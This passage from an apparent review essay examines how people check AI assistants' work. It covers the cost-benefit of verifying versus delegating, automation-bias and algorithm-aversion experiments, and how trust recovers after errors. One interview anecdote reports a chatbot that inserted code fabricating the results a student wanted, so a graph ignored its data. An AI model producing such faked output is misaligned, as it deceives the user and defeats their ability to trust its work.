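In the paper's main example, success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. The worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand, and the AI succeeds at 65%, so accepting the AI's work unchecked loses the worker an average of 14 × 0.10, or 1.4 units per task. If this worker is so bad at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worth the effort, they should delegate every task when doing it by hand takes 1.5 units of effort, and none when it takes 1.3. Two workers of almost equal skill can therefore behave in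 opposite ways.

The switch is abrupt because every delegated task brings the same average gain or loss, so if one is worth delegating, they all are. But in the basic model, someone who already delegates and gradually gets better at checking moves smoothly from no checking to a little and then to more. Huang and colleagues found that this change also becomes abrupt if a little effort catches almost no errors, as on the slow-starting curve.

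A small improvement in the AI can also lead a worker to switch to delegating, and the work can get worse as a result. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, accepting its work unchecked takes only 0.7 units of effort per task. A worker who needs 1 unit to do a task by hand would then start delegating, and their success rate would fall from 75% to 70%.

Huang and colleagues do not model learning, so the effect of one caught error near such a boundary has to be inferred. They do consider workers with mistaken beliefs, including one who thinks the AI succeeds 60% of the time when the true figure is 65%. One error could produce that belief. Suppose a worker starts with an estimate of 65%, held as firmly as if it came from twelve tasks. One more failure lowers the estimate to 60%, and the expected cost of accepting the AI's work unchecked rises from 1.4 units to 2.1. A worker who needs 1.75 units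 of effort to do a task by hand would go from delegating everything to delegating nothing, and would then get no new evidence about the AI that could change their mind. A worker who needs 3 units would keep delegating as before.

Near the boundary, the error would therefore do harm mainly by reducing use of the assistant. But the real boundary is probably less sharp. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises faster as a worker delegates more, workers close to the boundary delegated some of their tasks instead of all or none. They also have not tested the switches on people. They fitted the model to one radiologist's readings of 38 cases to show how to estimate its quantities from data.

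### Workers and employers want different amounts of checking

The person who checks a draft often does not bear the loss from the errors they miss. Suppose a missed error loses a company 600 minutes of work, but the analyst who missed it loses only 60 of those minutes. With a κ of 5 and a repair time of 10 minutes, the break-even error rate is 10% for the analyst and 0.85% for the company. If 5% of drafts are wrong, the company would do best with a check of 8.9 minutes, while the analyst would do best not to check at all. If a caught error raised the analyst's estimate of the error rate from 1% to 2%, they would still not check, although the company would do best with 3.5 more minutes of checking than before.

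Huang and colleagues build the same conflict into their example. The employer values success at 26 units more than failure, compared with 14 for the worker, and bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. The worker who needs 1.75 units of effort per task gains 0.35 units by accepting the AI's work unchecked, while the employer loses about 2.1. If one caught error made this worker too pessimistic about the AI and sent them back to working by hand, the employer would benefit.

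An employer who can observe checking could pay for it directly. In the example, a small reward for each unit of checking effort widens the range of workers who check and narrows the range whose work gets worse with AI. A bonus for successful work also leads some workers to check more, but the employer pays it for every success, including successes by workers whose behavior hardly changes.

### Do people weigh the cost of checking?

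These calculations all assume that people compare the cost of checking with what is at stake. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in five experiments with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, or how often participants accepted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong.

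The first three experiments varied how hard it was to check a suggestion. When participants saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's route on the maze made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, which people could solve without much help. In the largest mazes, the highlighting reduced overreliance, because participants could look for where the route crossed a wall instead of solving the maze themselves.

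Making the route harder to follow removed this benefit. Some participants got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") that they had to trace across the maze, and they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no route. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may not be zero, but the result fits a very low κ.

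The fourth experiment varied the stakes. Its 114 participants worked only on the largest mazes and earned a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and fifty cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, whether or not they could see the AI's route. An analyst should check for longer when errors matter more, and these participants seem to have done so.

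In the last experiment, the researchers estimated how much people would pay for easier checking. Participants could answer for 100 credits, worth only ten cents, without seeing the AI's route, or accept fewer credits to see it. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions. They also valued a highlighted route more in a medium maze than in a small one.

These results support the direction of the predictions but not the formulas. The researchers recorded which answers people accepted, not how long they spent checking, so the results can't show whether anyone checked for close to the best length of time. The largest bonus was fifty cents, and a participant who accepted a wrong exit harmed no one else. The researchers also note that small changes to the interface, such as adding a progress bar, affected the results in pilot studies.

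Participants learned whether they were right while they practiced with the AI, but not during the test. Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld this feedback because people are particularly sensitive to seeing an algorithm make a mistake, and the researchers did not want opinions of the AI to change partway through. The experiments therefore show how people respond to the cost of checking and to the stakes while their view of the AI stays roughly the same, but not how they respond after a caught error changes that view.

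## Do people check more after catching an error, and for how long?

Vasconcelos and colleagues kept their participants from learning about the AI's mistakes, so their study can't show how catching one affects checking. A team at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this with 88 engineering students who used a diagnostic aid for a simulated spacecraft, making sure that some of them encountered an error. One early error made those students check more thoroughly for the rest of a two-hour session, but the difference was small and added no measurable time. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported the experiment in *Misuse of automation* (2010). *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describes it more fully, as the second of two experiments.

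### Supervising a simulated spacecraft

The students supervised a life-support system that ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An alarm then turned red and the aid displayed a diagnosis. If the student confirmed it, the aid carried out the repair. If the diagnosis was wrong, the alarm stayed red and the student had to control the system by hand until they found the right repair. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so checking competed with other work.

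The program hid the data students needed to check a diagnosis. They had to click on a tank level, flow rate or graph of past values to see it, and it disappeared again after ten seconds. The researchers had worked out which readings were necessary to verify each diagnosis, typically two to four. They used the click log to calculate what share of these readings a student opened between the alarm and the decision to accept or reject the diagnosis. They also timed that interval, so they could measure how thorough a check was separately from how long it took.

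Training took about four hours on the first day, and the students had to pass a test on the second. On the third day they practiced with the aid, which made no mistakes during practice. The researchers told them it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to cross-check every diagnosis. They then randomly divided the students into four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. Every group then received either five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The researchers told all the students to expect a longer session than they got, so they didn't know when it was about to end.

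Students were randomly assigned to encounter the early error or not, so the experiment makes the comparison that defines the residual verification cost. The error was also hard to miss, because the alarm would have stayed red for anyone who confirmed the wrong diagnosis.

### Two hours of more careful checking

The researchers tracked checking over four thirty-minute blocks in the two groups that received twenty correct diagnoses. The early error increased checking. Students who had encountered it opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, while the others opened 92.0%. This difference did not change significantly from one block to the next.

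The students also rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. Ratings fell sharply after the early error and were still low after five correct diagnoses. They then recovered slowly, and Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about twenty correct diagnoses to make up for the one error. Checking did not decline as trust recovered, so the ratings alone would not have shown the error's lasting effect.

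The time between the alarm and the decision did not differ significantly between the groups. If an average diagnosis needed three readings, the more careful students opened only about three more readings than the others over twenty diagnoses. Even if they looked at each for the full ten seconds, the extra readings would take about half a minute over two hours, or less than two seconds per diagnosis. In the first of the two 2012 experiments, students with the same kind of aid took an average of 21 seconds to identify a fault, so such a small difference would be hard to detect among 44 people. The experiment shows that a caught error made checks more complete, but it does not establish how much time the extra checking took.

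The wrong diagnosis at the end of the session tested whether the extra care was useful. Nine of the 44 students who had not encountered an early error (20.4%) made a commission error by confirming the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The next table divides these students by how many correct diagnoses came before the final error.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
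|---|---|---|
| No early error | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Early error | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit is in the left-hand column. This could be chance, since there were only eleven commission errors and the number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect. But all the students whose clicks show the lasting change in checking are in the right-hand column, where the groups differed by one person. So the experiment is stronger evidence that careful checking lasted than that it still prevented errors two hours later.

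### How far the result applies

The students who had not encountered an early error already opened 92% of the necessary readings, so an error could add eight percentage points at most. Someone who checks one answer in four could increase their checking by much more. This ceiling also makes it hard to see how quickly the effect fades, because a student who became very wary and then gradually relaxed might still open every necessary reading for a long time.

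The measure also leaves out readings that were useful but not necessary. In the first experiment, where the aid made no early errors, students opened fewer of these optional readings as the session went on, but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. People can therefore check less without any change in the second experiment's measure.

These users had also learned which readings to open for each fault, and the researchers had told them to check every time. The early error may have worked mainly by giving them a reason to follow that instruction. People who use a chatbot at work often have no such instruction and no list of what to check.

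Students also needed only one click to see a necessary reading. In the first experiment, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest checks but 91.1% for the hardest, which required them to try out changes to the system as well as read data. Finding three filings and searching them for the right figures takes an analyst more work than even the hardest of these checks, so the analyst may not keep checking for as long.

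Twenty correct diagnoses are also too few to show when the extra checking would end. In the earlier example with a Beta(1, 99) belief, analyst A's extra checking stayed constant for the first 17 correct briefs and lasted for 135 briefs. Over two hours, a belief that changes this slowly would produce the same flat pattern as a permanent change of habit. Manzey and colleagues point out that the effects of experience with automation usually develop over months or years, which a laboratory session has to compress into hours.

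The early error also came before the aid had built up much of a record. When the aid's first error came after twenty correct diagnoses, students' trust ratings also fell sharply, to slightly below where they had started. But the session ended there, so the experiment cannot show how a late error affects checking, as when an analyst finds the first wrong figure in the thirtieth brief.

### Encountering a failure and being warned of one

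All 88 students had heard that the aid could fail, so the early error had an effect beyond that of the warning. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had tested this difference directly in a 2008 experiment with 24 participants and a similar simulation. Some participants saw the aid fail occasionally during training, while others only heard that it could. According to Trattner's summary, those who had experienced failures checked the aid's advice more.

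About a fifth of the participants in that experiment later followed a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that these people generally accepted the aid's diagnoses without checking them properly, and that this was more common among those who had never seen the aid fail. The type of failure also matters. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report that when the aid had missed faults during training, people checked its alarm function more but not its diagnoses.

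The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic and concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid without weighing the other evidence. Consistent with that, 18 of the 42 students who had an aid in the first of the 2012 experiments followed its first wrong diagnosis, even though the researchers had explicitly warned them to check. Similarly, in one trial that Blanchard and colleagues cover, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice.

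Training that includes real failures looks more promising because it reduces the problem, but the evidence comes from small experiments. Some people who had encountered a failure still followed a wrong diagnosis.

### Looking but not seeing

In the first experiment, 18 students followed the wrong diagnosis, even though 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The readings were not too hard to interpret, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

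Aid users who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit, while those who missed it spent about as long as before. The two groups had spent similar amounts of time per reading while the aid was still correct, so those earlier times did not predict who would miss the error.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as the students had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis and asked them what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted it, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which is what the aid's diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower. The fifth student had noticed the contradiction but could not clearly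 explain why he had followed the aid anyway.

The researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had trouble recalling the readings they had checked. A memory test cannot prove that the students who missed the error never took in the numbers, because they may have noticed them and then forgotten. But in the first experiment, the students who missed the error did not slow down when the data contradicted the aid, which also suggests that they were not paying attention.

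Spending more time on checking therefore doesn't always catch more errors. The search formula assumes that the user is really searching during every extra minute, but an analyst who opens the filings for the fiftieth time and only glances at the figures may find almost nothing. The lawyers who opened the article behind an expert's citation and overlooked the citation's wrong title and authors may have made a similar mistake. If a caught error leads only to more clicks, the user spends time checking without getting much protection from it.

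### Why chatbot studies rarely answer the question

Most of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed did not measure checking. Many tried to make people more skeptical or more likely to check, but recorded only whether people followed the answer, so the researchers could only assume that skepticism or checking had changed. Blanchard and colleagues suggest tracking behavior, such as which sources people open and how they revise answers. They would also record successful checks separately from attempts, to identify people who checked but missed the error.

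A few studies log checking, and their participants checked at rates well below the 92% ceiling. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who received an answer with links to sources clicked at least one link in 318 of 1,232 cases, or about 26%. Clicking helped when the answer was wrong, but the study did not compare clicking before and after a participant caught an error.

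*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) logged how people responded to wrong answers while looking at them, and compared several ways of showing users how uncertain an AI was. With one of these displays, participants clicked on links for about 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. With no display, participants did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. If users cannot tell which answers to check, they will miss many errors.

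Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people followed a consistently wrong AI less often when they could discover its errors. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for a particular answer. The AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the inaccurate AI persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one.

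These percentages show that people can encounter several errors in a row without becoming warier. They measure reliance, though, so they leave open whether anyone checked more. In the life-support simulation, the red alarm provided the feedback.

### A browser log of checking

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) is the chatbot study closest to the life-support experiment. Its 199 participants each answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong about three of them. They could also search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The questions came in random order, so it was random whether the chatbot's first answer was right.

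A wrong first answer did not lead to significantly more checking. People whose first answer was right did more checking by opening ordinary web pages, though this difference was not significant either (p = .080). The result is weak evidence about caught errors because participants were not told which answers were wrong, and many who got a wrong first answer may not have realized it.

Nearly three in four of the 199 participants also behaved the same way throughout, with 82 opening ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. An error could have made those 82 check for longer, but a count of questions checked would not show it. A study that reports only average checking could also miss a large response among the minority who check only some answers.

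Opening more ordinary web pages also did not predict more accurate answers. Consulting other AI tools did, but people chose which sources to use, so the tools may not have caused the improvement. A smaller study of web search and chat, *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), also found almost no correlation (0.03) between using a verification tactic and answering correctly across 88 search sessions.

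Participants may have read the search results carefully and still reached the wrong answer, because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which search results conflict or mislead. Opening the sources was more useful in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where they tended to be accurate and relevant. Checking is likewise more useful for an analyst who has the original filings and reads them.

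### Does checking fade with use?

Participants in the browser study sent the chatbot fewer messages over the six questions, which the researchers attribute to fatigue, but their visits to ordinary web pages did not fall significantly. Six questions are too few to learn much about habits at work.

Checking faded more clearly in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), a study of people who used an AI to help plan work for a team of AI agents. Participants often checked intermediate results early on, but checked less in the second half of the session as they hurried to finish. Their trust rose from 3.6 before the task to 5.5 during it, on a seven-point scale. They had rated their own habit of verifying at 5.3 out of 7, so self-reports may not reflect how much people check late in a session.

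The study suggests that fatigue and deadlines could shorten the effect of a caught error. It does not contradict the life-support result, because it did not compare people who had caught an error with people who had not. The life-support students had other tasks, but they had to stay for the whole session and could not finish early by skipping checks.

### What long-term users say

Surveys and interviews cover longer periods, but they depend on what people remember and choose to report. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly daily chatbot users. About two-thirds said they double-checked information before acting on it, and there was no detectable correlation between trust and checking (r = .01). For these users, checking may have become a routine that no longer depends on trust. The life-support students likewise kept checking carefully after their trust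 had recovered.

In the browser logs, by contrast, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sources. The two studies used different measures. Pyae asked one question about trust and one about checking, while Yazan and colleagues combined four questions about trust with a record of behavior. The logs are better evidence of what people did, but even they cannot show whether a change in trust would change a particular person's checking.

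The stakes also affect what people check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users in German-speaking countries, found that participants often verified outputs that mattered for their work or personal lives, but usually accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. After catching an error, someone may therefore check client briefs more often but still not check recipes.

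*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed accounts of what follows an error. The researchers interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university between May and September 2025. All but one used AI chatbots, and 31 said they verified answers outside the chatbot. The researchers describe a cycle in which a failure makes a student aware of a risk, and the student finds a way to reduce it, such as checking, and then a reason to accept the risk that remains. The next failure starts the cycle again.

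One doctoral student had used ChatGPT heavily to write code for statistics. After the student had spent two hours trying and failing to get it to do a complicated task, a graph it had produced stayed the same whatever data went in. The AI had inserted a function that generated the results the student wanted to see, and the student had accepted the code without noticing. The student then went back to checking documentation and programmers' forums first, and used the chatbot only as a last resort. This continued after the graph was fixed, but the change also followed the earlier failure and a growing worry about forgetting how to code, so the student's account can't show how much of the change was due to the one error.

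Thirty-five of the 36 students mentioned made-up answers, so there is almost nobody to compare them with. The interviews can show the ways students respond to errors, but not how much checking time one error adds or how long the extra checking lasts.

In response, 22 of the students stopped using the chatbot for some tasks but kept using it for others. One stopped using it to find research papers after it kept inventing them, reasoning that sorting the real papers from the fake ones would take at least as long as finding papers without it.

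## Does one error make people stop using the assistant?

The student who stopped asking a chatbot for research papers had repeatedly caught it inventing them. Few experiments isolate the effect of a single error on use. Most show people several errors, and people then often rely on the machine less, even when it is more accurate than they are. The little evidence about single errors suggests that reliance drops less, and people can rely on the machine again once it works well.

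### Choosing the worse forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people. In three, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Participants then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The human forecasts were usually their own, but in one study they were someone else's.

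Four of the studies randomly assigned what participants saw before they chose whether to use the model. Some saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made their own forecasts and learned the results, some did both, and some did neither. In all four studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. In the first business-student study, the choice applied to ten forecasts, and each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar. The model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

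Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, although in one of the airline studies the difference could have been due to chance.

Many people still chose the model after seeing its errors. In the largest study, 795 participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The effect was larger in the first business-student study, where the published test statistics imply a correlation of 0.38 between seeing both forecasters perform and rejecting the model. The implied correlations were 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies, where the model's errors were about half the size of the participants'. The model's bigger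 advantage in the airline studies may have weakened the reaction, but those studies also recruited different people and paid smaller bonuses.

These participants saw fifteen forecasts of students' results or ten of states' ranks, and most were wrong to some degree, so they had seen many errors rather than one. The model missed a student's actual percentile by about 23 points on average. Judging by the bonuses it would have earned, about twelve of the fifteen forecasts would have missed the five-percentile target. Most of these errors were also unavoidable, because nobody can predict a student's success exactly, whereas copying a net income from the wrong quarter is an avoidable mistake.

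Seeing the model perform made people's beliefs about it more accurate. In the first business-student study, people who had seen neither forecaster expected 47% of the model's forecasts to hit the target. Those who had seen only the model expected 28%, and the true share was about 18%. They were right to think less of the model, but they overrated their own forecasts, expecting 33% to hit the target when about 14% did.

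Mistaken beliefs do not explain the whole effect. People who had seen both the model and the human make forecasts expected the model to hit the target 37% of the time and themselves 32%. Dietvorst and colleagues report that people who had seen the model perform still chose the human most of the time. Most people who were equally confident in both also chose the human.

Participants in these studies could not check or adjust the model's forecasts, so they could act on their doubts only by rejecting the model. An analyst who doubts an assistant's draft can check it against the filings. The studies show that people may give up a better forecaster after seeing its errors, but people would probably do so less often if they could check its work.

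### One, three or five confident mistakes

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) varied the number of errors. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether they were right. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

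The AI was normally right 70% of the time. Its right answers had confidence scores between 45% and 85%, and its wrong answers between 20% and 55%. After ten normal questions, the AI gave some participants between one and nine wrong answers with scores of at least 70%, then returned to normal. The table gives bets and earnings in cents, with earnings counted from the nineteenth question.

| Confidently wrong answers | Participants | Change in bets | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings |
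|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 207 |
| 1 | 27 | −0.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 188 |
| 3 | 39 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 193 |
| 5 | 30 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 158 |
| 7 | 30 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 147 |
| 9 | 30 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 118 |

One confidently wrong answer lowered bets by half a cent, which could be chance (p = 0.24). Three or five wrong answers lowered bets significantly. Seven or nine did not lower bets further, but they did lower earnings further.

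The difference in bets also lasted. People who had seen one confidently wrong answer bet 0.4 cents less than the comparison group both up to question 40 and after it. Among those who had seen five, the difference grew from 1.2 cents to 1.5. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones recovered better. Those who had seen nine confidently wrong answers judged 72% of answers correctly up to question 40 and 84% after it, while the comparison group judged 92% correctly throughout.

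About three of the AI's first ten answers were wrong, so even the people in the second row had seen other errors, but this was the first one with a high score. Until then, every answer with a score above 55% had been right, so participants could have bet the full ten cents on any such answer. After one confidently wrong answer, betting less was reasonable. It lost them money only because the AI went back to normal, which they could not have known in advance.

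Another group got five right answers with confidence scores of only 10–40%. They lowered their bets less than people who had seen five confidently wrong answers, but afterwards they earned about 4.2 cents a question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the comparison group. Misleading scores therefore reduced earnings almost as much when the answers were right. Some of the loss after a confident error may occur because people no longer have a useful score, rather than because they think the AI is wrong more often.

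Bets are also an imperfect measure of reliance. A participant who thought an answer was wrong could bet ten cents that it was, so a small bet may reflect participants' doubt about their own judgment rather than about the AI. Participants also had no other way to do the task. The experiment shows how confidence changes with the number of errors, but not how many errors it takes before people stop using an assistant.

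In a further test, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and mathematics questions and gave participants confidently wrong answers to only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants distinguished between the two, but more than half of the drop carried over to questions on which the AI had not changed.

### Are people harsher on machines than on other people?

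Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans who make the same mistakes. Two later experiments gave participants the same kind of support under different labels, and neither found them less forgiving of a machine.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, came closest to testing a single error. They analyzed data from 87 people in the United Kingdom who played the manager of a flood protection organization. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast a river's water level, saw advice, and could revise their forecast before learning the true level. Everyone saw the same advice, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The advice was badly wrong in the first round, when anyone who followed it lost 30% of their initial tokens, and good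 in the other nine.

The researchers measured how far people moved from their first forecast towards the advice. Someone who first forecasts 400 centimeters, sees advice of 500 and settles on 440 has moved 40% of the way. After the bad advice, people's use of the algorithm's advice did not fall significantly more than their use of the expert's, and it grew more over the later rounds. Across the experiment, people moved an average of 40% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 31% towards the expert's.

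One severe error at the start did not put people off an algorithm that then performed well. Participants also saw the advisor's average error over 34 earlier periods, which gave them a reason to treat one bad forecast as an exception. Without that record, they might have reacted more strongly. Every participant received the bad forecast, so the experiment can't show how much more they would have used the advice otherwise.

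In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues used a simulated X-ray task in which the support was perfect at first, then made errors, then became perfect again. Participants believed the support came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Their trust and reliance fell after the errors and recovered when the support improved, and they forgave the AI about as readily as the humans. But they trusted the AI less than the expert overall, so a low trust rating after an error may partly reflect a low rating before it.

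The idea that people are harsher on machines is often based on the perfect automation schema, psychologists' term for a tendency to expect machines to be flawless. Experiments have not always found this expectation. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* describes a series of experiments that extended the idea to AI, where it did not hold in the first application the researchers tested.

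People also differ in what they expect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes earlier research in which people who believed that automation works either perfectly or not at all lost more trust after errors, while people who just had high expectations did not. The all-or-nothing belief is like the earlier example with two kinds of assistant, where one error is strong evidence of having the bad kind. Someone with that belief may be updating sensibly from a poor starting assumption.

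*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) recounts a different explanation, which Einhorn proposed in 1986: people may think that algorithms are bound to err while humans can be perfect. But every group of participants in *Algorithm Aversion* thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast.

They did think humans were better at learning from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that this belief helps to explain why people avoid algorithms, and that drawing attention to an algorithm's ability to learn can reduce this avoidance. They call the belief "often faulty", but whether it is wrong about an AI assistant depends on the product. A colleague who has mixed up two quarters will probably remember the correction next week, but an assistant that starts each conversation afresh may repeat the mistake, so the user has good reason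 to be less forgiving of it.

### How trust and use recover

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured people's trust in an automated aid after its every success and failure. The 75 participants had to recognize pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, they picked one of two pictures, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

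Wrong recommendations lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, while right ones raised it by 1.2 to 1.9, so one error canceled out about three correct recommendations. Researchers often call this a negativity bias, but giving a rare error more weight than a success also fits Bayes' rule. By the end, average trust was 57 for the least reliable aid, 74 for the middle one and 82 for the best, so people had learned roughly how good their aid was.

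The outcome of a trial also affected trust. Trust fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led people to abandon a right answer, but by only 3.7 when they kept their answer despite the advice. This difference is harder to justify, because the aid's mistake was equally good evidence about its reliability in both cases. An analyst who catches a wrong figure before sending a brief may therefore lose less trust in the assistant than one who hears about the error from the client.

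Seeing how an AI's predictions turn out can increase people's reliance on it. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. Participants predicted alone, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Those who were told the actual outcome after each prediction followed the AI more overall, but their accuracy improved only modestly.

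However, when people had followed the AI and found that their original prediction was better, they relied on it much less in later tasks and often moved away from its advice. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but it suggests that an error can reduce reliance for a while even when the AI's overall record increases it.

Trust ratings can also change for reasons other than errors. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell during a period without errors and rose after a failure. The researchers had expected neither change, and growing familiarity with the robot could explain the rise.

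In an experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada, participants' trust in an aid kept falling even after it had become perfectly accurate. The aid helped them judge whether images were mostly blue or mostly orange, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. The researchers suggest that people stopped paying attention to an aid that had been useless at first. Participants got no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to notice that it had improved.

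With only two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, and it makes about 25 errors in its first 50 trials. So the result shows that people may give up on an aid after many errors, not after one. When the laboratory started another group with an aid that was right 70% of the time, trust rose as the aid improved.

People may use an aid more even if they do not trust it more. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the task with a direct measure of use. Participants answered first, then saw the aid's recommendation and could switch. Their trust did not change significantly whether the aid got better or worse. But the group whose aid improved switched to its answer more often over time, while the group whose aid got worse switched less often. The difference between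 these trends was significant, though neither trend was significant on its own.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told participants the right answer after every trial. Trust still stayed flat as the aid's reliability changed, and people who had started with the poor aid trusted it less throughout. Their accuracy rose as the aid improved, which suggests that they were using it. In the life-support simulation, trust recovered while careful checking continued. Trust and use did not change together in these experiments, so a trust rating is a poor guide to whether someone has given up on an assistant.

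### When giving up the assistant makes sense

Whether users lose by relying less on an assistant depends on what they do instead. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* could not check the model's work, and their alternative was a less accurate human forecaster, so choosing the human lost them money on average. More users may now be in that position. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives the example of radiology, where AI systems now outperform experts at detecting cancer in scans.

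*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* puts the critical level at about 70–75% reliability, below which an aid may lead to more errors and slower work than having no aid. But that range comes from research on automated decision aids and does not apply to every task. An assistant that is often wrong can still be useful if its work is quick to check and doing the job by hand is slow.

The ninety-minute brief shows how much the alternative matters. If q is the believed error rate, the earlier figures give these net values in minutes per brief, compared with writing it by hand:

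draft sent unchecked = 84 − 600q

draft checked in full = 66 − 69q

Suppose the analyst thinks the assistant may be one of two kinds, so one error raises their estimate of its error rate from 2.9% to 14.1%. The table compares the ninety-minute brief with one that takes thirty minutes by hand, with the other figures unchanged.

| Time by hand | Believed error rate | Sent unchecked | Checked in full | Best choice |
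|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 2.9% | +67 | +64 | Send unchecked |
| 90 minutes | 14.1% | −1 | +56 | Check the draft |
| 30 minutes | 2.9% | +7 | +4 | Send unchecked |
| 30 minutes | 14.1% | −61 | −4 | Write by hand |

For the ninety-minute brief, the analyst should start checking drafts rather than go back to writing by hand, which would waste about 56 minutes per brief. On these figures, checked drafts would save time until about 96% of them were wrong. The true limit is probably lower, because an assistant that bad would make several errors per draft and repairs would take longer than ten minutes.

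For the thirty-minute brief, checking takes up most of the time the assistant saves, so the same error is a good reason to stop using it. The student who gave up looking for papers with a chatbot reasoned similarly. An analyst with a Beta(1, 99) belief, whose estimate rises only to 2%, should change nothing in either case.

The case for no longer using the assistant for the thirty-minute brief depends on assuming that handwritten briefs contain no errors. If one handwritten brief in a hundred contained an error that took 600 minutes to fix later, writing by hand would take an extra six minutes on average, and a checked draft would again be slightly better. Users who notice the assistant's errors but forget their own will tend to stop using it too soon.

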